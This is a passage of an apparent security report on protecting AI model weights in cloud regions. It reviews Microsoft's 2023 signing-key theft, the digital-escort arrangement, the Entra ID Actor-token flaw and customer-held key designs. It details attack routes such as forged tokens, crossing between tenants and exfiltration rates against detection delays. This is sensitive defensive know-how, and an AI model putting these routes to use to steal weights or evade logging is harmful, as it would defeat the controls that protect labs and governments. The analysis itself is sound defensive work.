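The first known break-in took place on 15 May 2023. There may have been earlier ones, because the Board heard that Microsoft based this date on logs it normally kept for only 30 days. Storm-0558 signed its own tokens with the stolen key and used them to read mail through Outlook's web service. It kept access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

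The intrusion affected 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts, most of them in the United States. The organisations included the State and Commerce Departments, four foreign government bodies and three think tanks. The individual victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also found a list of all the department's email accounts, according to TechRadar's *Chinese hackers stole 60,000 US government emails in Microsoft breach*.

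The hackers could have taken much more, because the key and the flaw together gave them access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's business email service. The key could also have opened other applications that trusted it, either by design or because their developers had made the same mistake. Microsoft believes that the hackers kept the operation small to avoid detection. The number of victims is therefore a poor measure of how much a single signing key can open.

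### How the State Department found them

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the attack. On 15 June the department's security staff noticed something odd in its mail systems, and the next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log that records every time a program opens a message, and flagged programs that did not normally read a given mailbox. The activity could have been innocent, and the rule had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft that day.

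The department had this log only because it paid for a premium licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft a week later and asked for its own logs. Microsoft switched on detailed logging but had collected no such records for the preceding weeks. It first told Commerce that the hackers had taken data on 21 June, but logs later showed that they had been reading the department's mail since at least 6 June. A lab can't obtain logs after a break-in if they were never collected, so it should have full access logs from its first day in a region.

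Microsoft then needed ten days to understand what had happened. It assumed that the hackers had used ordinary methods such as stolen passwords or infected devices. On Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' devices, particularly iPhones and iPads, but the devices turned out to be irrelevant. On 26 June Microsoft realised that someone outside the company was using its key to sign tokens. It soon blocked the key, and the hackers almost immediately tried phishing to get back into the same mailboxes.

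The delay would matter even more for model weights. Suppose a thief with a forged token had spent the 31 days from 15 May to 15 June copying the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples. Through an outbound link limited to 1 megabit per second, the thief could have taken about 335 gigabytes. A copy compressed to one bit per parameter is only 125 gigabytes, so the thief would have had all of it before the first alert. At 100 kilobits per second, the thief would have had just over a quarter of it. A lab should set its bandwidth cap according to how long it might take to notice a theft, and a month is realistic even when a well-funded customer is watching closely.

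A rule like Big Yellow Taxi would raise fewer false alarms at the lab than at the State Department, because only a few approved programs need to read a model's weights, while thousands of officials use email on many different devices. This depends on the region's storage service keeping an accurate log that the lab can read.

### What Microsoft still does not know

After the discovery, Microsoft listed 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. One was that an insider had copied the key during its creation, and another was that the hackers had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. For each hypothesis, teams tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could not happen again in the same way, and that Microsoft would now detect it.

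#### The crash-dump explanation

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an apparent explanation of the theft. Microsoft said that a system which signed consumer tokens had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump. Software should have removed any keys from the copy, but a timing fault left the signing key in. Staff moved the dump from the isolated network where Microsoft signs tokens to a debugging system on the corporate network, which was connected to the internet. A scan for keys missed it. Storm-0558 then took over the account of an engineer who could use the debugging system. Microsoft had no logs of the theft and called this the most probable route.

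Microsoft soon realised that part of the account was wrong, because it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Board this in November 2023 but left the original version on its website until 12 March 2024, when it published a correction after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft also revised its description of the timing fault, which could have affected whether a dump left the isolated network but not whether the key was in it.

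Microsoft called the errors "not material", but the Board disagreed. Customers who believed the first version would have thought that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. A company that does not know how it lost a key cannot be sure that the route is closed or that the thief took nothing else. The Board considered it unresolved whether Storm-0558 had obtained other keys.

#### The present state of the evidence

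In its March 2024 correction, Microsoft kept a broader version of its theory. Its "leading hypothesis" was still that operational errors had let key material leave the signing environment, and that the hackers had then reached it in a debugging system through an engineer's account. The Board, however, heard that the crash dump was no more probable than other explanations. These statements are compatible because a key can leave a secure system by mistake without being in a crash dump. Wiz's *Microsoft signing key compromise*, a summary by a cloud security company, is suitably cautious, saying only that the debugging server may have contained such a dump.

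Microsoft still does not seem to know how the hackers stole the key. Its *Securing our future* (April 2025) referred to the methods that the company "suspect[s]" they used. Its announcement of the July 2026 progress report on its security programme does not mention the theft.

### What the theft means for isolation

Microsoft already kept its signing system separate from ordinary office work. Staff needed background checks, separate accounts, secure workstations and hardware login devices to enter the production environment, and they could not use email or browse the web from it. Microsoft described the environment as "highly isolated" but did not call it air-gapped. The system logs in customers all over the world, so an air gap would hardly have been possible.

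If the leading hypothesis is right, Microsoft staff moved the key out while trying to fix a fault, so the hackers did not need to break through this isolation. Microsoft says that its rules at the time did not forbid moving crash dumps out of the signing environment, and that they now do. The same mistake could happen in an isolated region if its operators send fault reports to colleagues outside. The reported failures in removing and detecting keys strengthen the case for keeping crash data inside.

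But the hypothesis may be wrong. If hackers had broken into the signing system over a network, disconnecting a region from the internet would be a much stronger defence, but Microsoft found no sign of such a break-in. If an insider had taken the key, clearances and two-person rules would matter more than network design. Microsoft looked for evidence of an insider, found none and considers this unlikely. Nobody has ruled out any of these explanations, so a lab should prepare for all of them.

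#### Which cloud the hackers reached

When it first disclosed the attack, Microsoft (2023) said the victim organisations were "in the public cloud". The White House said the intrusion "affected unclassified systems", according to Insurance Journal's *Chinese Hackers Accessed Government Emails, Microsoft Says* (2023). Defense One's *China-linked hacker hits State Department email accounts* (2023) reported that US and Microsoft officials described the accounts as unclassified. None of these sources, nor the Board's report, says that Storm-0558 reached a classified region. This is good evidence about the known victims, but it does not prove that every classified region was safe, because a successful attack on one might well stay secret.

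It is less clear which version of Microsoft's email service the US agencies used. The State Department had a licence designed for government customers. Microsoft's *Exchange Online for US government environments* lists three environments (GCC, GCC High and DoD), but neither Microsoft nor the Board has specified which of them, if any, the hackers reached. A government licence also doesn't show that the infrastructure is separate, since Microsoft describes some of its regional services as segregated enclaves of its commercial cloud. Given Microsoft's reference to the public cloud, the agencies were most likely using commercial infrastructure or a government service built on it.

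A lab that bought a government service after reading about this attack might therefore still depend on the commercial identity system.

### Would a separate identity system have stopped it?

A properly separate identity system would almost certainly have stopped this attack. The mail service accepted the consumer key because the key was on the shared list. An isolated region would have its own list containing only the region's keys, and its services could not fetch the commercial list over the internet. Even a service with the same programming mistake would reject the stolen key's signature because it would have no matching public key to check it against. The hackers would also have needed a computer connected to the region, whereas in 2023 they could read the mail from rented servers.

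This goes further than what Microsoft had in 2023. Microsoft managed its consumer and business keys in separate systems and meant each key to work only in its own system. But the services that accepted the keys had access to both sets, so the separation depended on each development team writing the right check. When a provider says that a region has a "separate identity system", the lab should ask whether it also has a separate list of trusted keys, and how that list changes.

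The same flaw could still cause trouble within a region. Suppose a provider runs one identity system for the lab's researchers and another for its own maintenance staff, and publishes both sets of keys in one list. A thief with the maintenance key might then be able to sign in as a researcher. An ordinary update could introduce such a mistake.

A separate identity system would help even less with the other failures. The table compares them with what might happen in an isolated region with its own keys and at a site the lab runs itself.

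| What went wrong at Microsoft | In an isolated region with its own keys | On the lab's own air-gapped site |
|---|---|---|
| An infected device from an acquired company joined the corporate network | Hackers could study the region's design and code, but could not log in from there | Hackers could still learn about any software the lab bought from the provider |
| Staff stopped changing keys after an outage | The provider's staff could make the same decision | The lab's staff could make the same decision |
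| Mail accepted keys from another identity system | The region would reject commercial keys, but might confuse its own | Less likely, if the lab has only one identity system |
| Key material may have left by mistake | Possible wherever operators export fault data | Possible, but the lab controls every export |
| Microsoft did not notice the forged tokens | The lab would depend on the provider's monitoring unless it had its own | The lab would have to do all the monitoring |
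| Microsoft had no logs of the key's theft | The lab might never learn about a theft | The lab could keep the logs for as long as it liked |

The second row is relevant to any lab that believes it would manage its own keys better. Microsoft's engineers stopped changing keys because a change had caused an outage, and a lab in the middle of an expensive training run would feel the same pressure. A small site has fewer services to update, and its staff could practise the change on spare machines. But a lab that has never run an identity system should not assume it will be more disciplined than Microsoft, which has more than a billion customers.

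A lab that runs its own site would have a clear advantage in finding out what went wrong, because it holds the evidence. In 2023 only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and it gave them incomplete logs. It also delayed contacting CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, until it could confirm more details. Congressman Don Bacon received an email from Microsoft advising him to change his password, suspected that it was fraudulent, and learned of the intrusion from the FBI a month later. A lab that depends on a provider should have a contract that requires its provider to call a named person within hours, even if the provider does not yet know the cause.

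### How Google, AWS and Oracle differed

The Board asked other large cloud providers how they protected logins. It found that they had each redesigned their systems in a different way after Operation Aurora to deal with stolen keys, while Microsoft had not sufficiently updated its older systems.

Where possible, Google gives each token it issues a unique number and records that number in a database, so that it can detect a token forged with a stolen key even if the format and signature are perfect. It has shortened the validity period of tokens that still work without this check, and it changes keys automatically where it can. Such a database would have been effective against Storm-0558, which used tokens that Microsoft's identity system had never issued.

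AWS avoids tokens that work for whoever holds them. Each user or role has its own secret key, from which the software derives narrower signing keys. These sign each request, so someone who intercepts a request to read one file can at most repeat it, not change it to read another file. Oracle requires each customer to have its own public and private key pair and to sign every request with the private key. In both designs, a stolen key should expose one user or customer instead of everyone.

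Oracle's approach looks particularly useful for a lab. If the lab alone holds the private key, a thief who breaks into the provider's identity system finds only the public key. To get in, the thief would have to make the system accept a new key, and the lab could set an alarm to detect that change. None of the three designs would help if someone at the provider altered the software that checks the signatures.

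The companies should be ranked with some caution, because the Board's descriptions come from meetings with each provider and it does not report testing their systems. The descriptions also cover the companies' cloud services in general. The isolated regions probably use the same designs, but a lab should have each provider confirm this. The comparison does show that a large cloud provider could avoid Microsoft's weakness, since at least one major provider was already using each of the protections that the Board recommended.

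### What Microsoft has changed

The Board judged that several of Microsoft's decisions reflected a culture that put too little weight on security. It recommended that the chief executive and directors take direct charge of a public reform plan, and that the company consider delaying new features until it had made substantial improvements. It was also troubled that Midnight Blizzard, a different state's hacking group, had got into Microsoft's corporate email only months after the first attack.

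By then Microsoft had begun the Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme announced in November 2023. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2024) reported that the company had assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to it and had tied senior leaders' pay to security. Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board and was the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity during the review, credited the company with "significant effort" in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024).

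Microsoft's first changes to its signing keys addressed the failures of 2023 quite directly. By September 2024 it was creating, storing and automatically rotating the token-signing keys of both identity systems in hardware security modules, and keeping the related security logs for at least two years. Protecting the keys this way is consistent with NIST guidance, which, according to Biometric Update's *NIST warns token security remains a critical weakness in cloud federal systems*, treats signing keys as the most critical part of token security and recommends stronger protection for them in more sensitive systems.

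Microsoft then began moving the services that sign tokens to confidential virtual machines, whose encrypted memory should make it harder to copy a key while the service is using it. Microsoft has also been moving its applications from their varied token-checking code to standard libraries, since the mail flaw came from a missing check. The table gives the published figures, including those in Microsoft's *Secure Future Initiative what's new*, which summarises the November 2025 report.

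| Date | Protection of signing keys | Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's own applications checked by standard libraries |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Keys in hardware security modules for the public and US government clouds | More than 73% |
| April 2025 | Consumer signing service moved to confidential virtual machines; Entra ID move under way | 90% |
| November 2025 | About 95% of Entra ID's signing machines moved | More than 94% |

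Microsoft's latest announcement, *Securing our future* (2026), does not update either figure. It reports that "cross-boundary credential isolation" had reached 98.7% in July 2026, up from about 94% in April 2025. This measures progress in removing stored secrets that could let an intruder move from one customer account, environment or cloud to another. A lab in an isolated region would worry about a similar risk, but Microsoft doesn't specify how many secrets the remaining 1.3% represents or where they are. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) counts three of the programme's objectives as having reached their target and three more as nearly complete. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025.

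These improvements would make the 2023 theft much harder to repeat. High percentages can still mislead, because a thief may need only one unprotected signing machine or one application that skips a check. Even if the key is in protected hardware, an intruder who controls the signing service could use it to sign a false token without seeing the key, so Microsoft still needs to recognise tokens that it should not have issued. The company reports high coverage for such a check on its critical tokens, but gives no number.

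The most important gap for a lab is that Microsoft's September 2024 update, which covers its "public and United States government clouds", does not specify whether these include Azure Government Secret and Top Secret. The update suggests that the ordinary government clouds had needed the same repair as the commercial one. Before relying on either classified cloud, or on a private region built to the same design, a lab should ask Microsoft when that region's signing keys last changed, whether they have ever been outside protected hardware, and how far back the logs go.

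## Examining the provider: support staff, shared identity software and certification

Storm-0558 used a stolen key to read the email of Microsoft's customers, but other weaknesses at the company could have let attackers in without one. Engineers in China helped maintain unclassified Defense Department clouds for nearly a decade, and in 2025 a security researcher found that a token from a test account could give access to almost any organisation's Microsoft directory. Isolation would have prevented some of these problems. However, an isolated region still runs the provider's code, and the officials who approve the region still depend on what the provider tells them.

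### Digital escorts

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, revealed the support arrangement in July 2025. DISA lets only US citizens, US nationals and permanent residents work on systems that hold the Defense Department's sensitive unclassified data. Microsoft's engineers live all over the world, so its contractors hired US workers with security clearances, known as digital escorts, to enter commands for them. A typical job went like this:

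1. A cloud service needed support, and a Microsoft engineer in China took on the ticket.
2. An escort in the United States picked up the same ticket and met the engineer on a Microsoft Teams call.
3. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall, and sent the commands.
4. The escort pasted the commands into the government's cloud.

Microsoft said its global workers had no direct access to customers' data or systems, but the engineers chose the commands, and many escorts could not tell what those commands would do. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, told ProPublica that an escort would have "no idea" if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. He also thought that the engineers could disrupt only a limited range of systems, and that an escort at least provided a recording and a witness.

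Insight Global, one of the contractors, advertised an escort job starting at $18 an hour. Applicants needed a Secret clearance, but technical skills were only "highly preferred". One escort said the company's team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China. Insight Global says it assesses candidates for technical skills and trains them. Microsoft had other safeguards, including audit logs, automated code reviews and an internal approval process called Lockbox. ProPublica did not identify any attack through an escort, but a malicious command that looked like routine maintenance might be hard to find years later.

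Microsoft chose this arrangement largely because of cost. Defense officials had suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the cloud directly, but Indy Crowley, the Microsoft manager who dealt with them, said this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government. He called escorts "the path of least resistance". A provider running a private region for a lab would face similar pressure. Only a few engineers may understand a service well enough to repair it, and during an outage both the provider and the lab would want their help, wherever they were.

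#### Which clouds the engineers reached

The escorts worked in Defense Department clouds at Impact Levels 4 and 5, below the classified level. DISA told ProPublica that the department used escorts in "select unclassified environments". ProPublica reported later that month that Microsoft had a similar arrangement in its Government Community Cloud (GCC), which serves civilian agencies, including parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce Departments. Microsoft also used China-based engineers in GCC High, a more restricted version of GCC.

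None of this reporting describes the engineers working in a classified region, and Microsoft says that cleared US citizens operate Azure Government Secret, as DISA requires. But the requirement alone is weak evidence, because Levels 4 and 5 also had a rule against foreign access, and Microsoft designed the escorts to work around it.

The isolated network offers better protection because an escort working in a Secret region could not paste commands straight from an internet call. But if the cleared staff could not repair a fault, they might describe it to an outside specialist, write down the answer and type it in. Isolation would therefore have prevented the live sessions but not necessarily the reliance on engineers elsewhere. Those engineers could also write code for the commercial cloud that later enters the region as an update.

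A lab's own air gap would not remove this second problem. ProPublica found that a team in China maintained the version of SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, that customers install on their own servers. In July 2025 Chinese state hackers exploited flaws in that version to break into the systems of hundreds of companies and agencies, including the National Nuclear Security Administration. It is unclear whether anyone on the team was involved in the attacks. Microsoft said that a US-based engineer supervised the team and that managers reviewed its code. It also said that it was moving the work elsewhere. A lab's SharePoint server behind an air gap would have had the same flaws, but hackers could not have reached it over the internet.

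#### The ban and its limits

Three days after the first report, Microsoft announced that "no China-based engineering teams" were still providing technical assistance for Defense Department clouds, according to Windows Central. The announcement did not cover engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere, who also worked on those systems. ProPublica's *Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (2025) reports that the Pentagon sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern in August about a "breach of trust". The Pentagon also opened an investigation into whether the China-based staff had put anything in the code, and ordered an outside audit. It did not reply when ProPublica asked in December how the two inquiries were going.

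New Pentagon rules in September 2025 banned staff from China and other adversarial countries. According to ProPublica, escorted engineers from "non-adversarial countries" could still work on the clouds if their escorts were technically qualified in the system concerned. Providers also had to log the identities and countries of origin of both engineer and escort, and the commands they ran.

Congress then put the ban into law in the defence policy act of December 2025, which covers direct and indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. ProPublica and Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) both describe a ban on people in those countries, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a ban on their citizens. A lab that wants to use a Defense Department cloud should check the act's wording,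 because a ban on citizens would also exclude a Chinese researcher living in California.

DISA seems to have tightened the rules again in June 2026. According to InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the revision, DISA now treats every provider employee with access to the information systems as an administrator. Those employees need the background investigation required for a Secret clearance, even on unclassified clouds. Escorts can accompany people such as cleaners and delivery workers around the building, but an engineer who isn't eligible for electronic access can no longer get it by working with an escort. If this reading is right, digital escorting in its old form would break the rules unless an official approved a temporary exception.

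These rules protect the Defense Department's data, so a lab in a private region would have only the protections in its contract. The SL5 draft requires a fully vetted escort for suppliers' engineers, but Microsoft's escorts had also passed government vetting and still lacked the knowledge to judge the work. NIST's older guidance on maintenance visits had already called for "technically qualified" escorts. The lab could use its own engineers as escorts, have the provider submit scripts in advance, and refuse to run anything those engineers did not understand.

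### A flaw in shared identity software

Microsoft's Entra ID gives each business or government customer a "tenant", a separate directory of its users and their permissions. Tenants in the public cloud share the same software. In July 2025 a researcher found a way to cross from one tenant into another. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the official record of the flaw, rates its severity 10 out of 10.

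The finder's account, *One Token to rule them all* (2025), traces the flaw to "Actor tokens", which let Microsoft's own services act on a user's behalf. Exchange, for example, uses them like this:

1. An old Microsoft login service gives Exchange an Actor token with a genuine signature, valid for 24 hours.
2. Exchange puts the Actor token inside a second token, which names a user and that user's tenant. This outer token has no signature.
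3. Another service checks the signature on the inner token and handles the request as if the named user had sent it.

The receiving service also needed to check that both tokens came from the same tenant, but Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing directories, did not. The researcher obtained an Actor token in a test tenant, wrote a different tenant's ID in the outer token and could then read the other tenant's directory.

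An attacker would have needed only the target's tenant ID, which is public, and the internal number of one of its users. Microsoft assigns these numbers in sequence, so guessing a valid one would have taken minutes or hours. An attacker could also have found them in other tenants, which store the internal numbers of their guest users from other organisations. The person who found the flaw estimated that an attacker moving between tenants in this way could have collected enough information within minutes to compromise most tenants in the world, but tried the individual steps only on test tenants.

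An attacker posing as a tenant's most senior administrator could have taken control of everything the customer kept in Azure, which for a lab could have included the storage holding its weights. Customers' usual login restrictions did not apply to Actor tokens, so no setting in Entra ID would have helped. A second check on the encryption keys, using the lab's own login cards, might still have stopped the attacker from reading the weights.

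The lab might not have noticed the intrusion. Nobody logged the creation of Actor tokens, and customers had no record of what anyone read through Azure AD Graph. Changes to a directory usually left a record, but it appeared to show a real administrator making them. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal data, which is only moderately reassuring because much of the activity left no logs.

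Microsoft received the report on 14 July, released a fix only three days later and added further restrictions in August. But the mistake resembled the missing check that had exposed government email in 2023. Microsoft had spent much of the time since then improving its token checks but had missed an old interface.

#### What it means for an isolated region

The finder had no access to Microsoft's national clouds, the separate versions it runs for particular governments and countries, and so could not test them. *One Token to rule them all* describes an attack from the public cloud on a national cloud as unlikely, because national clouds sign tokens with their own keys. The finder speculated that an attack between two tenants of the same national cloud would probably have worked.

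An isolated region's separate keys and lack of an internet connection would almost certainly have kept out an attacker in the public cloud. But if the region had the same flaw, a hacker who took over one customer's account might have been able to reach the others. A lab renting space in a shared region would therefore depend on its neighbours' security as well as the provider's. It could avoid this at a private site with one tenant, provided that the provider's maintenance staff did not use a second tenant.

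The fix also had to reach every copy of the software. Microsoft took three days to repair the public cloud but has not disclosed whether its classified regions had the flaw or when any fix reached them.

### Stolen source code

Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that works for Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the email accounts of senior Microsoft executives in November 2023. Microsoft detected the intrusion on 12 January 2024 and disclosed it a week later. In March, Microsoft (2024) said the hackers had used information from the stolen emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft was still trying to get the hackers out almost four months after the break-in. Microsoft had found no evidence that they had compromised any systems it hosts for customers.

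Microsoft did not say in its statement which code was stolen, so the code may include software that runs in classified regions. The overlap could be large, because Microsoft says it developed Azure Government Secret using the "same principles and architecture" as its commercial cloud.

Having the source code for an isolated region's software makes it easier for a thief to find flaws without being noticed. The thief can search the code privately for months instead of experimenting on a running service, where the provider might see the attempts. The thief still needs a way into the region, such as a bribed employee or an infected computer on a connected classified network, but could arrive with a tested method for getting from there to the weights.

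AI has made such searches much faster. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April 2026. Anthropic had given Microsoft early access to the model so that Microsoft could repair its software before hackers had similar tools, but the model found bugs faster than the company could fix them. A state with stolen code could now run the same kind of search with stronger models.

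This matters more for an isolated region, where fixes tend to arrive late. The lab should agree with the provider on a maximum delay for critical fixes and ask how often the provider has exceeded it in its existing regions. On its own site, the lab could choose open-source software for many tasks. Attackers can read that code too, but the lab could use its own models to search it for flaws and fix them without waiting for a supplier.

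The stolen emails also contained passwords or other secrets that customers had exchanged with Microsoft, and the hackers tried to use them. A lab with an isolated region would still discuss contracts and faults with its provider, probably over ordinary email. It should keep network diagrams, login details and descriptions of unfixed weaknesses out of those messages.

### What an accreditation checks

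Before the Defense Department authorises a cloud, the provider writes a system security plan explaining how it will meet the requirements. The provider hires and pays an outside firm to assess whether it meets them, and government officials decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

ProPublica obtained the plan that Microsoft submitted to DISA in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages, the plan said that screened operators would escort "non-screened personnel" who needed access to Azure Government. DISA accepted the plan, which did not mention that some of these personnel were foreign citizens working in China, or that the escorts might be employees of a staffing company.

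Microsoft maintains that it disclosed the escort arrangement, and the plan does describe escorts. But officials could not weigh the risk of engineers in China if they did not know about them. John Sherman, the department's former chief information officer, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question". Microsoft said it had demonstrated the process to Kratos, the assessor it paid, but not directly to federal officials.

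Inspectors can themselves test whether an alarm works, scan servers for missing updates or try to break in. They depend heavily on the provider's account for things that are harder to check, such as how its staff solve an unusual fault or how data moves through millions of lines of code.

Complaints do not always make up for what other checks miss. In 2024 a former Insight Global contractor warned a Defense Department hotline about the escorts. DISA's inspector general interviewed the contractor and three other people, closed the case and passed the information to DISA's management. A year later, a DISA spokesperson at first could not find anyone who had heard of the practice.

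#### Approval without the missing evidence

Reviewers who ask the right question may still not get an answer. In 2020 Microsoft sought approval for GCC High from FedRAMP, the programme that reviews cloud services for federal agencies. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the reviewers wanted diagrams showing how data travelled between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. They began with Exchange, expecting to move on to the other services. After three years, 480 hours of review and 18 detailed technical meetings, they still did not have what they needed, and the programme's director ended the review.

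A new director restarted the review in 2024. The second team managed to examine only Exchange and Teams, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP still approved GCC High that December, largely because agencies were already using it, but attached conditions and a warning about unknown risks. Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation and has met the conditions. Its representative also argued that FedRAMP had no clear standard for the diagrams.

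According to ProPublica, FedRAMP had also approved the cheaper GCC, which Storm-0558 broke into in 2023. Officials sometimes accept risks they do not fully understand, and later customers may not realise how little the first reviewers saw. The Justice Department's decision to use GCC High encouraged other agencies to do the same.

GCC High is an unclassified service, and its history does not show that officials approved a Secret cloud in the same way. IL6 is stricter, and DISA can run its own penetration tests. Still, a lab would be relying on the care of officials whose work it could not check. It could ask to read the security plan and pay for its own assessor. The assessor might begin by asking, for example, how anyone outside the region could influence a command that runs inside it.

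#### What became of yearly validation

After the 2023 theft, the Cyber Safety Review Board called for yearly validation of large cloud providers' security practices. The Trump administration has since disbanded the Board, so it cannot follow up. FedRAMP is poorly placed to take over. It has roughly two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. The agency that runs it told ProPublica that its role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have the information to decide.

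The defence policy act of 2025 created a narrower form of oversight. It required the Pentagon to brief congressional committees on its changes to cloud access by June 2026, and then every year for three years, covering security incidents and how well the controls work. A lab would not necessarily learn anything from these briefings.

### Microsoft and the other providers

Microsoft's security failures are unusually well documented. A government board investigated the 2023 theft and published its findings, and ProPublica's *Zero Trust Archives* collects 18 stories about Microsoft's security published since 2024. Other providers may have had fewer problems or received less scrutiny, so hearing less about a provider's failures is not a good reason to choose it.

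There is some direct evidence that providers differ. FedRAMP's reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the kind of diagrams that Microsoft did not. Tony Sager, a former NSA computer scientist who worked with all three companies, said Amazon and Google had built their clouds from the ground up, whereas Microsoft's was "not designed for this kind of isolation". Microsoft answered that it supports a much wider range of products and has made stronger isolation a priority since 2023. A provider that struggles to map its own data flows would also find it hard to prove what crosses the boundary of a private region.

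AWS told ProPublica that it does not use personnel in China to support federal contracts, and Oracle said much the same. Neither company ruled out using engineers in other countries. Google claimed more broadly that the staff who support its sensitive government systems meet the required location, citizenship and clearance rules. These are the companies' own claims, and they concern government work, not a private region for a lab.

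Assessments of other companies can also go wrong. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former employee of Accenture, a consulting firm that runs a cloud platform for the government. Prosecutors allege that the employee hid the platform's weaknesses from outside assessors and told colleagues to conceal its true state during demonstrations. The employee has pleaded not guilty. Accenture says it reported the matter itself, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

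The table compares the Microsoft cases, including the 2023 key theft. All the systems known to be affected were unclassified. The government may never disclose an intrusion into a classified region, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

| Incident | Route | Customers reached | Would an isolated region have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing-key theft, 2023 | Forged login tokens | 22 organisations and 503 personal accounts | Almost certainly, if it had its own keys |
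| Midnight Blizzard, 2023–24 | Corporate email, then source code and internal systems | No hosted customer systems, as far as Microsoft knew in March 2024 | No, because the theft took place outside; hackers could use the code to prepare an attack on the region |
| Digital escorts, until 2025 | Commands from engineers in China | Unclassified defence and civilian clouds; no publicly known attack | The live sessions, yes; instructions carried in by hand or code in updates, not necessarily |
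| SharePoint attacks, 2025 | Flaws in software on customers' own servers | Hundreds of companies and agencies | Attacks from the internet, yes; the flaws would still be there |
| Entra ID flaw, 2025 | Actor tokens used in other customers' tenants | No known victims; nearly every public-cloud tenant was vulnerable | From the public cloud, almost certainly; from another tenant in the region, perhaps not |

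## Reducing what must be taken on trust

Microsoft's failures did so much damage partly because its customers had few defences of their own. A lab in an isolated region can add its own by holding the encryption keys, using machines that the provider's staff cannot log in to, and verifying which software each machine started before releasing the weights to it. It can then question the provider about its login system and put its remaining demands in the contract. This order is sensible because each measure covers something the earlier ones miss. AWS documents several of these measures in detail, but mostly for its ordinary cloud, so a lab should confirm that each one works in the isolated region.

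### Keys that the lab holds

Cloud storage normally uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a root key, which stays inside a hardware security module, encrypts the data key. The provider usually owns that module. AWS's *External key stores* describes an alternative in which the customer keeps a root key in a module of its own, outside AWS's data centres. For model weights, it would work like this:

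1. The storage service gets a new data key from AWS's key service and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The key service encrypts the data key with a root key that AWS holds.
3. The lab's module encrypts the result again with the lab's root key.
4. The storage service saves the twice-encrypted data key next to the encrypted weights.
5. When somebody wants to read the weights, the lab's module removes the outer layer and AWS's key service removes the inner one.

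Neither AWS nor the lab alone can decrypt the data key. All requests to the module pass through a proxy that the lab runs, so the lab can log every request and refuse any of them. The lab can block all new requests by turning off the proxy.

AWS advises most customers against this arrangement because it makes failures more likely. The lab cannot open its files or start its machines if its module or network link fails, and delays of more than about 250 milliseconds can have the same effect. The lab also loses the weights if it loses its root key. In an isolated region, the lab would also need a private link between the region and the module. That link could have very low bandwidth, because a 256-bit key is 32 bytes long.

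According to AWS's *Key stores*, external stores "are not more secure" than standard ones, because with either kind AWS employees cannot retrieve a customer's keys or use them without permission. This reasonably addresses the risk that someone steals the key itself. But a forged login token would also count as permission, so the lab still needs a second check that uses its own login cards.

The lab can build that check into the proxy. AWS sends the proxy the name of the user who made each request, but that name comes from AWS's identity system, so a request made with a forged token would arrive under a real researcher's name.

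The lab can guard against an altered storage service by encrypting the weights on its own machines before uploading them. Only the GPU servers then need to decrypt them.

None of this protects weights in use, since accelerators need them unencrypted. The kill switch does not stop a running model either. AWS services that already have a data key in memory keep working until the customer shuts down the resource or the stored copy of the key expires. Amazon's S3 storage service may keep a key for a few minutes, but a model may run for weeks. In an emergency, a lab could cut the power at a private site, but in a cloud region it would have to shut down the machines as well as the proxy, preferably by a method that does not depend on the provider's control plane.

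### Keeping the provider's staff out of running machines

On a conventional cloud server, somebody with administrator rights over the physical machine can usually read the memory of the virtual machines on it. AWS has tried to remove that kind of access with Nitro, the system beneath all its modern virtual machines. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes three main parts:

- **Nitro Cards** are small separate computers inside the server. They handle its network traffic, storage and commands from the control plane, which leaves the main processors free for customers' work.
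- **The Nitro Security Chip** holds the main processors back at startup until a Nitro Card has checked their firmware. It also puts a barrier between those processors and the baseboard management controller, which administrators use for remote repairs.
- **The Nitro Hypervisor** divides the server into virtual machines and assigns GPUs to them. It has no network software and no command line, so an administrator has nothing to log in to.

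AWS's staff maintain the servers through a fixed set of logged commands. AWS says none of these commands gives even its most privileged employees access to customers' data. But this also prevents engineers from investigating some rare faults on the affected server. They have to work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware, and a lab should never use its real weights in that test.

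In 2022 AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review the design of its Nitro System. The resulting report, *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), examined seven of AWS's claims, including that employees have no way to log in to the servers and that the servers run only tested and signed software. It concluded that the design supported all seven.

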